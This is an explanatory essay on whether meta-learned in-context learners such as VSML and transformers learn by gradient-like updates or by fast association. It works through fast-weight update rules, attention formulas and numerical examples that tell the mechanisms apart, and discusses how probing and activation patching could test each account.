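# Gradient-like updates or fast association: how meta-learned in-context learners learn, and what looking inside them can show

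## How a network with fixed weights can learn

A trained neural network learns in context when it adapts to a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Large language models do this whenever a prompt demonstrates a task instead of describing it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study a simple case. Each line of their prompt has a short sentence, an arrow and an invented word. A complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter is followed by "bar", and a remark about a gorgeous evening with old friends is followed by "foo". After a dozen such lines, the prompt ends with the sentence "I would not go back to that place" and an arrow, and the model outputs "bar".

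The model has to infer from the lines above that "bar" stands for a bad meal, because nothing in its training taught it this. It does so in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the network's layers. It may fit a small internal model to the examples and correct it step by step, much as engineers train networks. Or it may store each example and later retrieve the label of whichever one resembles the new sentence. Either method would produce "bar" here, so the answer alone doesn't show how the network found it.

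### The outer and the inner loop

In the outer loop, called meta-learning, a training algorithm slowly sets the network's weights over many tasks so that the network becomes a learner itself. In the inner loop, the trained network quickly learns one task from the examples it is given. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, define a learning algorithm by its behaviour, as one that maps a set of labelled examples and a query to a prediction and whose predictions improve as the set grows. A network with frozen weights can meet this definition, but the definition doesn't specify how the predictions improve.

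The idea is much older than language models. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) used an LSTM, a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step and carries a state forward) with gated memory cells. They fed it sequences of examples, each from a different mathematical function. At every step the network received a new input together with the correct output for the previous input, and had to predict the current output. The correct output came one step late so that the network could not simply copy it. In their hardest experiment the functions were quadratics in two variables with six random coefficients. After training on 128 of them, a network of 5,373 weights could approximate a new quadratic from about 35 examples. The gradient descent in the paper's title refers to the outer loop. The experiment did not examine what the LSTM did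 during those 35 examples.

Two groups extended the method to reinforcement learning, where the learner receives rewards instead of correct answers. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems, in which the player repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payout rates. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new problems. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but worse than the Gittins index, the optimal strategy. When they removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built a similar system and described the weights as encoding the fast algorithm and the activations as holding its current state. They kept the activations between attempts at the same task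 and cleared them when a new task began.

Wang and colleagues stressed that the learned procedure can be very different from the one that trained the network. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in neural networks, makes the same point about learning rates, update rules and built-in biases. So although gradient descent trains nearly all of these networks, that is no evidence that they perform gradient descent internally.

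Other meta-learners from the same year were designed to learn by association. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave a network an external memory that it read by similarity, and showed it handwritten characters from five unfamiliar classes. They reshuffled the labels in every episode, so the weights could not store which character went with which label, and the network had to learn the pairings within each episode. It chose the right label 82.8% of the time on the second appearance of a class, compared with 49.5% for a plain LSTM, and 98.1% of the time on the tenth. The model in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) is built to answer with a weighted combination of the example labels.

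Language models gained the same ability without a curriculum of labelled tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to predict the next piece of ordinary text, and found that it could do many tasks after seeing a few demonstrations. They called the inner loop "in-context learning" and suggested that ordinary text supplies the outer loop because it contains repeated small tasks. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern it met in training.

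### Where the inner learner keeps what it has learned

A network with fixed weights must store what it learns from its input somewhere else. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, distinguish three kinds of store. A conventional recurrent network has a state vector of fixed size, which it overwrites at each step. A fast weight programmer has a matrix of fast weights, which change as the input comes in and act as the weights of an inner model. The trained weights that control them are called slow weights. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, keeps a growing list of vectors, adding new entries for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads.

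In a transformer, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. In the upper layers, the vector at the word "bar" can therefore carry information about both the word and the sentence before it.

Fast weights make it easy to write down what learning during a forward pass might consist of. Suppose the store is a matrix W, and an example arrives as an input k with a target v. The Hebbian rule adds the product of the two:

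W ← W + v kᵀ

The delta rule first checks what the store would already have predicted, and adds only a correction:

W ← W + η (v − Wk) kᵀ

Here η is a learning rate. If W already gives the right answer for k, the delta rule changes nothing, whereas the Hebbian rule adds the same amount again.

### Fitting and looking up

Gradient descent is the general method of which the delta rule is a small instance. It starts with a guess, measures the error on the examples, and moves the guess in the direction that lowers the error. For a linear model that predicts Wx, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write one step on the squared error over N examples as

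ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The bracket is the prediction error on example i. With the examples x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, a starting value of W = 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, successive steps give W = 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. The corresponding predictions at x = 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. For in-context learning, a gradient-like update is broadly any change to a stored estimate in the direction that lowers the error on the examples.

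*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) defines an associative memory as a function that returns approximately the value vᵢ when given the key kᵢ, for each stored pair. When a new input is used as a query, the memory's response depends on how close the query is to the keys. Fast association means storing an input with its label in such a memory after one or a few exposures, so that a similar input later recalls the label.

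Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, has this form. Trained matrices turn the content of each position into a key, a value and a query. The current position compares its query q with the keys of the positions it can read and takes a weighted average of their values:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(kᵢ·q/√D) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q/√D)

where D is the length of the key vectors. This is softmax attention: exponentiating sharpens the differences in similarity, and dividing makes the weights sum to one. Linear attention uses the raw similarities kᵢ·q as weights. A layer usually runs several attention operations side by side, and each of them is a head. One well-known type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

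On the two numerical examples above, a single softmax read with the inputs as keys and the targets as values returns about 3.9 at x = 3. It cannot extrapolate to 6, as a fitted line does, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 always lies between them. Behaviour can therefore sometimes distinguish fitting a line from averaging stored labels. For linear attention, however, a gradient step and an association can be the same computation.

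### The two accounts, and a third candidate

In the boldest version of the gradient account, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that a transformer learns in context by constructing an error function from the examples in its input and reducing it through gradient-based optimisation within the forward pass. Each attention layer would carry out one step, so the network's depth would correspond to the number of steps. The researchers contrast this hypothesis with explanations based on associative memory and on copying by induction heads, though they expected their findings on simplified transformers to cover only part of a complex process. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the account to transformers that predict every next element of a sequence. In these, successive attention layers would improve an inner linear model.

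Kirsch and Schmidhuber gave an early statement of the opposing view in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020). The 2021 conference version attributes the learning of their meta-trained networks to fast association, "qualitatively different from gradient descent". Gao and Gao give the fullest recent version of this view, for the foo/bar prompt. Each label token becomes a slot in a memory. The slot's value is the label, and its key is the class of the preceding sentence. Attention heads in the middle layers write this key into the residual stream. At the end of the prompt, heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored keys and copy out the labels whose keys match. Gao and Gao call this lookup gated because an early signal that some label has occurred more than once opens it. Their description contains no prediction error and no estimate that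 improves step by step.

A third candidate is Bayesian inference. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model learns in training to infer the hidden concept behind a document, such as its topic or format, because this helps it predict the next word. Given a prompt of examples, the model infers the concept that the examples share. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) writes the idea as

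p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c) p(c | x) dc

The probability of the answer y given the prompt x is an average of y's probability under each concept c, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a more recent statement of this view, in which the concepts come from pretraining and the prompt only evokes them. That would settle the question in Brown and colleagues' footnote in favour of recognition. The Bayes predictor is the best possible predictor under a stated assumption about how the tasks were drawn, and researchers often use it as a benchmark.

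The formula specifies which answer a learner should give, but not how to compute it. Suppose every training task was a line through the origin with a slope of either 2 or −2. One example, x = 1 and y = 2, is then enough to identify the slope, and the Bayes predictor answers 6 at x = 3. A network could reach 6 by matching the example against two slopes it remembers. It could also start from W = 0 and take one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, which gives W = 2. Xie and colleagues found in-context learning on their synthetic data in both transformers and LSTMs, which store what they have learned very differently. The Bayesian account competes with the other two only when it is combined with a claim about what happens inside the network. Alver and Precup (2021) made such a claim in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* They hypothesised that the activity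 of recurrent meta-learners acts as a belief state, a running summary of which task the agent is probably facing.

### Same answers, same states, states in use

"The network does gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and papers on the subject often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the network gives the same answers as gradient descent. In the first numerical example, a learner that runs gradient descent for long enough answers 6. A learner that calculates the slope directly, dividing the sum of the products xy (10) by the sum of the squares x² (5) to get 2, also answers 6. Their final answers agree on every query, although the second learner doesn't use gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues raised a related worry about parallel work by Akyürek and colleagues (2022), *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, in which trained transformers performed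 as well as models fitted by gradient descent, but it remained unclear whether training finds the weights that Akyürek and colleagues had constructed by hand to carry out a gradient descent step.

A stronger claim is that the network passes through the same intermediate states. If each layer takes one step, successive layers should contain 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The learner that divides 10 by 5 would not need these values. Researchers look for such quantities with a linear probe, a linear map fitted to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form.

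A layer might hold the value 1.5 as a by-product that no later layer reads, so finding it there does not show that the network relies on it. Testing the strongest claim, that the network uses these states to produce its answers, requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, replace a chosen activation with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes accordingly. Gao and Gao use pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place, such as a single sentence or label, so that any effect of the swap comes from that difference. In the numerical example, researchers could change the estimate from 1.5 to 2.5 halfway through. If two more gradient steps follow, the answer at x = 3 should be 6.375 instead of 5.625. If it stays at 5.625, the network is getting its answer from somewhere else.

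The same three tests apply to the lookup account. A network may give the same answers as a nearest-match memory without storing any pairs, or it may store pairs that its later layers don't use.

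## The claim that a meta-learned learner works by fast association

The 2021 claim about fast association is based on a comparison of behaviour. Using a method they call Variable Shared Meta Learning (VSML), Kirsch and Schmidhuber meta-trained a network to classify images, froze its weights, and plotted its predictions as labelled images arrived one at a time. The network learned the labels much faster than gradient descent did on the same images. In a separate experiment, they trained the same kind of network to imitate gradient descent, so we can't tell from the design alone how a trained network learns.

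### A network made of small networks

The simplest ordinary network for recognising handwritten digits has one weight for each pairing of a pixel with a class. VSML replaces each weight with a tiny LSTM. Images in MNIST, a standard digit dataset, have 784 pixels and belong to one of ten classes, so a single layer contains 7,840 LSTMs. They all share the same trained parameters, about 2,400 in total, but each has its own state. The whole system has about 257,200 state values, which serve as its fast weights.

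VSML is designed to have far more state values than trained parameters, about a hundred times more. A standard recurrent meta-learner with N neurons stores what it learns in roughly N activations, while roughly N² weights determine how it learns. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that with so many weights, the network tends to store solutions to its training tasks instead of a general method. VSML's LSTMs share their parameters, so none of them can specialise in a particular pixel or digit, and the learning algorithm does not depend on the order of the pixels or classes.

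At every step, each LSTM updates its state as follows:

s_ab ← f(s_ab, m_a, n_b)

Here s_ab is the state of the LSTM between input a and output b, f is the shared LSTM, m_a is the forward message from the input side, and n_b is the backward message from the output side. In a network with several layers, forward messages carry information about the input towards the output, and backward messages carry information about the error in the other direction. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a layered network, also passes information in both directions.

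The learner in Kirsch and Schmidhuber's plots has a single layer. Each pixel's value goes to the ten LSTMs attached to that pixel, which update their states and send out messages. For each class, the network averages the messages from the 784 LSTMs attached to that class to get a score. It then compares the scores with the correct label and sends an error for each class back to the LSTMs attached to that class. The layer runs twice per image. Any learning comes from the LSTMs' own updates, because no outside procedure works out how their states should change.

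The outer loop has to find 2,400 parameters that make these updates useful. Kirsch and Schmidhuber used evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes and needs no gradient through the inner loop. At each of 10,000 outer steps, they made 1,024 noisy copies of the parameters. Each copy started from random states and learned from 500 MNIST images. They then moved the parameters towards the copies that did well. They also tried ordinary gradient descent in the outer loop, which was less stable but gave qualitatively similar results.

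A copy's score was the sum of its prediction errors over all 500 images. Since the network predicts each image before it receives the label, it can only do well by learning from the images that came before. Mistakes on the tenth image count as much as mistakes on the four-hundredth, so the outer loop rewards fast learning. Kirsch and Schmidhuber chose this objective because they wanted a learner that needs few examples.

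### Training the architecture to imitate backpropagation

In the imitation experiment, which they call learning algorithm cloning, Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained the LSTMs to carry out backpropagation. Each LSTM had to keep a weight w and a bias b in two slots of its state. Given an input x, it had to output tanh(x)·w + b, as a connection in a small ordinary network would. Given an error, it had to change w and b by the amounts that backpropagation prescribes and pass the correct error back. They ran an ordinary network on MNIST and trained the LSTMs to match its activations and weight changes.

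They then froze the parameters and let the clone learn by itself. On MNIST it reached a test accuracy of 90% without a hidden layer and 87% with one hidden layer of 32 units. On Fashion MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing, it reached 80% and 76%. Real gradient descent did better. In the deeper network the clone's loss eventually started to rise, perhaps because small copying errors add up from layer to layer.

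The experiment shows that the VSML architecture permits gradient descent, so if a network trained from scratch learns in some other way, the reason isn't that such networks are incapable of it. But the clone's LSTMs had states of size 64, compared with 16 in the learner trained from scratch. The researchers also helped the clone by storing the activations from the forward pass and feeding them back in, keeping only the two slots for w and b between updates, and averaging these over batches of 64 images. It therefore remains unclear whether the smaller learner could run the same procedure unaided, or whether the outer loop would ever find it without explicit guidance.

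### The learner trained from scratch

No one specified the second learner's learning algorithm. On new MNIST images, it learned considerably faster than online gradient descent, which updates an ordinary network after every image. Kirsch and Schmidhuber measured cumulative accuracy, the share of correct predictions so far, counting only the prediction made when each image first appeared. They compared the learner with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with SGD using Adam, a common variant that adjusts each weight's step size separately. They had tuned both learning rates on MNIST, choosing 0.01 for plain SGD and 0.001 for Adam.

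The researchers ran the same frozen learner on Fashion MNIST to test whether it learned fast because its parameters contained knowledge of MNIST digits. It still learned well, though its final performance was slightly behind. A standard recurrent meta-learner with the same training overfitted heavily to MNIST.

Further tests used Japanese characters, a set of letters and digits with 62 classes, randomly generated points, and a task of classifying the sum of the inputs as positive or negative. In many cases VSML was about as accurate as SGD over the first 2,000 examples, with a small advantage early on. VSML also transferred much better than two meta-learners designed around fast memory, one with Hebbian fast weights and one with an external memory. Kirsch and Schmidhuber attribute the better transfer to parameter sharing. Their explanation would apply equally whether the shared rule took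 gradient steps or stored associations.

In a test on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the network saw one example from each of five unfamiliar classes and then had to classify a new example. VSML learned much faster than SGD with Adam, but more slowly than a standard recurrent meta-learner and one with an external memory. An associative memory should be good at binding a label after a single exposure, so this result fits poorly with the idea that VSML is an unusually fast associator. It fits better with the idea that VSML trades some speed for generality.

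The learner's early lead over gradient descent also disappears in longer runs. When Kirsch and Schmidhuber let it continue for 12,000 examples, SGD eventually overtook it. They call this the short horizon bias. Learning is fast at first and then flattens out because the outer loop optimised only the first 500 examples. A convolutional version, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, slowed down similarly on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

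More than one mechanism could explain the flattening. An associative store of limited size might run out of room, or new entries might interfere with old ones. A gradient learner whose step sizes suit the first 500 examples could also stall if those steps later become too small or too coarse. The long run shows what the outer loop selected for, but not which of these mechanisms caused the flattening.

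### What the researchers saw in the predictions

Kirsch and Schmidhuber examined individual predictions, which they call "introspection", to see how the learner's behaviour differed from that of SGD. They gave a learner meta-trained on MNIST a sequence of 20 digits. They describe the sequence as having two examples of each type, with the same digit always shown twice. For every position, they plotted the learner's probability for each of the ten classes and marked the correct and predicted classes. They made the same plot for SGD with Adam.

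After the learner misclassified a digit, it nearly always made a correct and confident prediction when the digit came up again. SGD made many mistakes and failed to adapt within the 20 steps. Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), reprints the plot, which has the exact probability in each cell. When a digit appeared for the second time, the learner gave its preferred class a probability of at least 0.89 in eight cases out of ten. SGD favoured one class for five images in a row, with probabilities between 0.77 and 0.99, and then another for the next nine.

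At the beginning of the sequence, VSML did worse than SGD. Before the first image, SGD gave every class a probability between 0.07 and 0.16. After one update, it gave a single class 0.77. That class must have been the correct one, because a gradient step on one example from such an even start raises the score of the correct class and lowers the rest. At the same point, VSML gave that class only 0.20 and gave a different one 0.37.

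SGD could therefore bind an image to its label after one exposure. But handwritten digits share many pixels, so an update large enough to teach the first digit also pushed the following digits towards the same class. VSML was better at adding a new label without the new and old labels interfering with each other. "Fast association" is a slightly misleading name for this difference in behaviour, since SGD can also recall an example after a single gradient step.

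Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested whether other settings would make SGD behave like their learner. They tried several learning rates and multiple steps on the same image, but in every case SGD either learned much more slowly or forgot earlier examples. The paper doesn't list the rates or the number of steps. Still, the trade-off makes sense for a method with one fixed step size, because SGD learns too little from each image if the steps are small and overwrites what it learned earlier if they are large.

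A longer plot covers 100 digits drawn without repeats from the full MNIST set, so the learner cannot succeed by recognising an image it has already seen. It learned more slowly than in the short sequence because the images varied more, but it still associated inputs with labels faster than SGD. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that the associations generalise to new images and that the learner does more than memorise.

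### Other explanations for the difference

The plots show only output probabilities, and none of the 257,200 state values where the learning takes place. Kirsch and Schmidhuber did not look for stored pairs of images and labels, or for a quantity that behaves like a weight under gradient descent. They also did not change any state to see how the predictions would change. The plots do establish that VSML gives different answers from SGD under the settings tested. To show that the mechanism also differs, one has to rule out other reasons for the different answers.

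One such reason is that the learner had far more preparation. Its outer loop ran for 10,000 steps, each with 1,024 copies and 500 images per copy, for a total of about five billion image presentations. SGD started from random weights, and only its learning rate had been tuned. We should expect a learner optimised to learn MNIST quickly to learn it faster than a general-purpose method does, whatever the learner's internal mechanism.

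Parameter sharing limits what this preparation can include. The parameters can't contain a template of the digit 7, because all the LSTMs share them, whatever the pixel or class. But they can contain much about how to learn from images like these, including how strongly to react to an error, how to treat bright and dark pixels, and how much to change early in a run compared with later. All of that would help a gradient learner too. For example, fixed step sizes were what held SGD back in the 20-digit sequence.

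The learner's inputs are another reason for caution. The error that comes back to the LSTMs is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For the cross-entropy loss that Kirsch and Schmidhuber used, which penalises a low probability on the correct class, this gradient has a simple form when a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

e_b = p_b − y_b

Here p_b is the probability given to class b, and y_b is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If all ten classes start at 0.1, the error is −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the rest. In an ordinary single-layer network with weights w_ab, one step of gradient descent is then

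w_ab ← w_ab − η x_a e_b

where x_a is the value of pixel a and η is the learning rate. The LSTM between pixel a and class b receives both x_a and e_b. It has a memory, so the two needn't arrive at the same moment, and its gates can multiply one quantity by another. Everything it needs for a gradient step is available locally, and only the multiplication and the choice of step size are left for the outer loop to discover. In a later chapter of the thesis, Kirsch writes out the same product of input and error for backpropagation and presents the VSML update as a generalised version of it.

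An associative learner could also use these inputs. The error is negative only for the correct class, so its sign identifies the label, and an LSTM could store the pairing of pixel and label while ignoring the size of the error. But the error shrinks as the prediction improves. Once the learner gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the error for that class is only −0.01, and very little information about the label still reaches the LSTMs. A Hebbian rule would have to amplify this faint signal to keep adding the same amount, whereas a delta rule would make a small correction to match the small error. The set-up therefore favours learning from errors, though this isn't evidence that VSML uses a delta rule.

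A more informative comparison would repeat the 20-digit test after giving gradient descent the same advantages as VSML. The outer loop could choose the starting weights for gradient descent, or a separate step size for each stage of learning. If this learner produced the same pattern of confident second answers, we could learn nothing about the mechanism from the pattern. The 2021 paper contains no such comparison.

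In an experiment in the December 2020 workshop version, Kirsch and Schmidhuber cloned backpropagation using random data, and the clone reached about 78% accuracy on MNIST and 63% on Fashion MNIST. They then meta-trained from this clone, optimising its loss on MNIST after 10,000 steps. The resulting learner was faster than the clone during the first few steps and about equally good later on, and it did no worse on Fashion MNIST. So meta-training also gave a faster start to a learner that began by imitating gradient descent. Its inner workings may have changed too, but the researchers did not examine them. The abstract of this version doesn't mention fast association.

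In a later comparison in the thesis, Kirsch meta-trained MAML and VSML on MNIST tasks with randomly transformed pixels and reshuffled labels. MAML's outer loop learns good starting weights, and its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent. The table gives the accuracy on the hundredth example, after 99 labelled ones.

| Dataset | SGD | MAML | VSML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.31% | 53.71% | 79.04% |
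| Fashion MNIST | 50.78% | 48.44% | 68.49% |
| Kuzushiji MNIST (Japanese characters) | 37.89% | 36.33% | 54.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.84% | 17.38% | 24.09% |

VSML does better in every comparison, and learned starting weights (MAML) did not help gradient descent on the three MNIST-style datasets. This somewhat supports the 2021 claim, since it removes one of the simplest alternative explanations. However, Kirsch suggests that MAML mostly works by reusing features, and that this helps little when every task scrambles the pixels in a new way. VSML's advantage can't come from such features either, because its parameters are shared. The experiment leaves open the possibility that VSML has learned better step sizes, because MAML is the wrong comparison for testing that.

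Kirsch and Schmidhuber infer that the learner acquired a learning algorithm and does not simply transfer learned representations of digits. Their main evidence is that it performs well on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment they meta-trained it on MNIST with 3, 4, 6 or 7 classes, three image sizes, and random linear projections, which mix all the pixels together. They then tested it with 5 and 10 classes, two new image sizes, new projections, and shuffled pixels. It performed about as well as on unchanged images.

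That inference seems right, and together with the results on Fashion MNIST it rules out the idea that the learner just remembers MNIST. But it doesn't help decide between association and gradient descent, because gradient descent also copes with such changes. Kirsch and colleagues point out that methods such as MAML inherit their ability to generalise from the gradient descent built into them. Kirsch also notes in the thesis that fully connected networks trained by SGD perform just as well when a random rotation mixes their inputs, and lists the properties that VSML shares with backpropagation: the same rule applies at every connection, it works for networks of any size, and the order of inputs and outputs doesn't matter. A learner with all these properties could be running a gradient-like rule, an associative one, or some mixture.

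Kirsch has not revised the claim since. The 2025 thesis repeats the 2021 wording about fast association almost unchanged and adds no measurements of the learner's states. Its section on follow-up work cites von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues for the finding that transformers can implement gradient descent, but does not revisit what the VSML learner does. The abstract describes VSML as "weight-shared LSTMs that implement gradient descent in their recurrent dynamics". This is accurate for the clone, which the researchers trained to implement gradient descent. No one has yet examined the states of the learner trained from scratch to test either description, fast association or gradient descent.

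## When a gradient step and an association are the same computation

For a linear model that starts from zero, one step of gradient descent produces the same weights as a Hebbian memory. If a network performs this computation, "it took a gradient step" and "it stored associations" describe the same thing, so it makes no sense to ask which one happened. Several of the best-known results about in-context learning concern models close to this case.

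An example with two stored pairs shows where the two descriptions agree and where they differ. The first key is (1, 0) with label +1, and the second is (0.6, 0.8) with label −1. Both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so they are fairly similar even though their labels are opposite. The learner has to predict the label for the query (0, 1), whose dot product is 0 with the first key and 0.8 with the second.

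### One step from zero

A full-batch gradient step uses all the stored pairs at once. For a linear model and squared error, with the division by the number of pairs absorbed into the learning rate η, the step is

W ← W + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wkᵢ) kᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, every prediction is zero, and the errors in the brackets equal the labels. The step therefore gives

W = η Σᵢ yᵢ kᵢᵀ

Apart from the factor η, this is what a Hebbian memory contains after storing every pair. To answer a query q, the model computes

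Wq = η Σᵢ yᵢ (kᵢ·q)

The right-hand side is linear attention with the labels as values. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) used this regrouping to show that attention without the softmax is equivalent to a type of fast weight programmer from the early 1990s. In the example, with η = 1, W is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), and the answer is −0.80.

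Starting from a different fixed W₀ changes little. The step then stores the errors yᵢ − W₀kᵢ instead of the labels. An attention layer can compute these errors from a token that contains both the input and the label, because W₀ is fixed in advance. The attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues constructed by hand relies on this.

The identity also holds for classification with cross-entropy loss, as Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) derive in *Softmax > Linear*. With zero weights, a model gives each of C classes the probability 1/C, so the error on an example is its label vector minus 1/C in every entry. The 1/C part shifts every class's score by the same amount, which doesn't change the output of the final softmax, so the answer depends only on the labels, weighted by similarity.

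A full linear regression would do something more. When the keys span the space, the weights that minimise the squared error are

W = (Σᵢ yᵢ kᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is the Hebbian memory, and the second corrects for the overlap between keys. Wang and colleagues point out that linear attention omits this correction, and they attribute its weaker performance to that. In the example, the correction changes the weights from (0.4, −0.8) to (1, −2), which reproduce both labels exactly and give −2 at the query. Gradient descent reaches the same weights if it runs to convergence.

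If the keys were orthogonal and of length 1, the correction would change nothing, and a Hebbian memory would already perform perfect regression. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a test with only a handful of them as inputs has little power to distinguish a network that fits a regression from one that only stores associations. Experiments therefore need inputs that overlap.

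### Correcting errors one pair at a time

Online gradient descent applies the same formula to one pair at a time, which is the delta rule. If W is the memory before the update, then afterwards it returns the following for the key k with label y:

Wk + η ‖k‖² (y − Wk)

With η = 1/‖k‖², this equals y, so after one gradient step the memory returns the correct value for the newest pair, whatever it held before. After a Hebbian update with a key of length 1, the memory instead returns Wk + y, which is correct only if it previously returned zero for that key.

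In the example, the first pair sets W to (1, 0). This predicts 0.6 for the second key, where the label is −1, so the error is −1.6. The update gives

W = (1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The memory now returns −1 for the second key and −1.28 for the query. But it returns only 0.04 for the first key, whose label was +1. The output for any older key changes by the correction times that key's similarity to the new key, here −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96. A Hebbian write would have lowered the first key's output by only 0.6, leaving 0.4. Error correction ensures the right output for the newest key, but when similar keys have opposite labels, it can make the outputs for older keys less accurate. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's plots show this kind of interference in ordinary gradient descent.

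Further passes over the pairs reduce the error. The delta rule's output at the query is −1.74 after the second pass and −1.91 after the third, and it continues towards −2. A learner that sees each example only once and keeps no copy of it cannot make these further passes.

Schlag and colleagues added the delta rule to linear transformers because of a limit on what a plain sum can hold. Keys with d dimensions can include at most d mutually orthogonal vectors, so further pairs must interfere with earlier ones. In their layer, the network first retrieves the value v̄ that the memory currently returns for the new key. It then blends v̄ with the new value v, using a write strength β between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token, removes the old value and writes the blend:

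W ← W − v̄ kᵀ + (βv + (1 − β)v̄) kᵀ = W + β (v − v̄) kᵀ

The left-hand form describes an edit to an associative memory, and the right-hand form is a gradient step with learning rate β. The delta rule therefore fits both accounts, and it differs from the Hebbian rule only in that it depends on the previous prediction. Irie and Gershman therefore treat many recent sequence models as fast weight programmers and sort them by their update rule.

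### Telling the rules apart from their answers

The table compares four learners on the same two pairs. The delta rule makes a single pass with η = 1. The softmax reader uses attention with a sharpness of 5, so it multiplies the similarities by 5 before exponentiating them.

| Learner | Answer at the query | Answer with the pairs reversed | Recall of the labels +1 and −1 | Answer after repeating the second pair |
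|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, or Hebbian memory | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.40 and −0.40 | −1.60 |
| Delta rule | −1.28 | −0.80 | 0.04 and −1.00 | −1.28 |
| Gradient descent to convergence | −2.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 and −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Softmax attention | −0.96 | −0.96 | 0.76 and −0.76 | −0.98 |

Of these learners, only the delta rule depends on the order of the pairs. But order dependence is weak evidence for error correction. Wang and colleagues describe how many recent layers shrink the whole memory by some factor before each Hebbian write, so that old entries fade. If this factor is one half, the memory returns −0.80 in the original order and −0.40 in the reverse order without computing an error. The absence of an order effect is equally ambiguous, because both full-batch gradient descent and a plain sum give the same result in any order.

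Recall of the old pairs is more informative. A plain sum weakens both labels equally, the delta rule keeps the newest and nearly erases the other, and converged regression restores both. Testing several queries also guards against different rules agreeing by coincidence. Two full-batch gradient steps with η = 1 give W = (0.64, −1.28), which returns −1.28 at the query, the same as the delta rule after one pass. But at the first key, the two full-batch steps return 0.64 and the delta rule returns 0.04. Similarly, the delta rule with the pairs reversed returns −0.80 at the query, the same as the Hebbian memory, because its last correction is along a key that has no overlap with the query.

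A third test is whether the answer falls outside the range of the labels. Softmax attention averages the labels, so it can't produce −1.28 or −2. But the Hebbian memory also leaves the range when the second pair appears twice, so an answer outside the range doesn't establish error correction. An answer inside the range doesn't establish averaging either, because regression also gives answers inside the range for some queries. In real networks, a later layer can also multiply the average by a constant and so widen the range. Doubling the length of the query helps distinguish softmax attention from the linear learners, provided that the network doesn't normalise its inputs. The answers of all the linear learners double, while the softmax answer only moves from −0.96 to about −1.00.

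Repeating a pair is the most direct way to distinguish the delta rule from the Hebbian memory, as the last column of the table shows. This test is reliable only when the learner can fit all the examples. If the labels conflict, converged regression also responds to repetition, because the repeated example has more weight in the total error.

### Softmax attention as a local average

Softmax attention gives the two labels weights of 1 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, which normalise to 1.8% and 98.2%, so its answer is −0.96. At zero sharpness the answer would be 0, the average of the two labels, and as sharpness increases it approaches −1, the label of the nearest key.

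Wang and colleagues also describe this as a regression. For each query, it looks for a single constant c that minimises

½ Σᵢ sᵢ (yᵢ − c)²

where sᵢ is the exponentiated similarity between the query and key i. The best constant is the average of the labels weighted by sᵢ, which is what softmax attention returns. Statisticians call this a kernel smoother. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) uses the same classification, with linear attention and the delta rule fitting a linear model and softmax attention fitting a smoother that has no fixed set of parameters.

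The comparison requires keys of equal length. The squared distance between a key and a query is ‖k‖² + ‖q‖² − 2k·q, so a larger dot product means a smaller distance only if ‖k‖ is the same for every key. Otherwise, long keys receive extra weight regardless of their distance from the query. Wang and colleagues use this to justify normalising keys and queries, which engineers already do to stabilise the training of large models.

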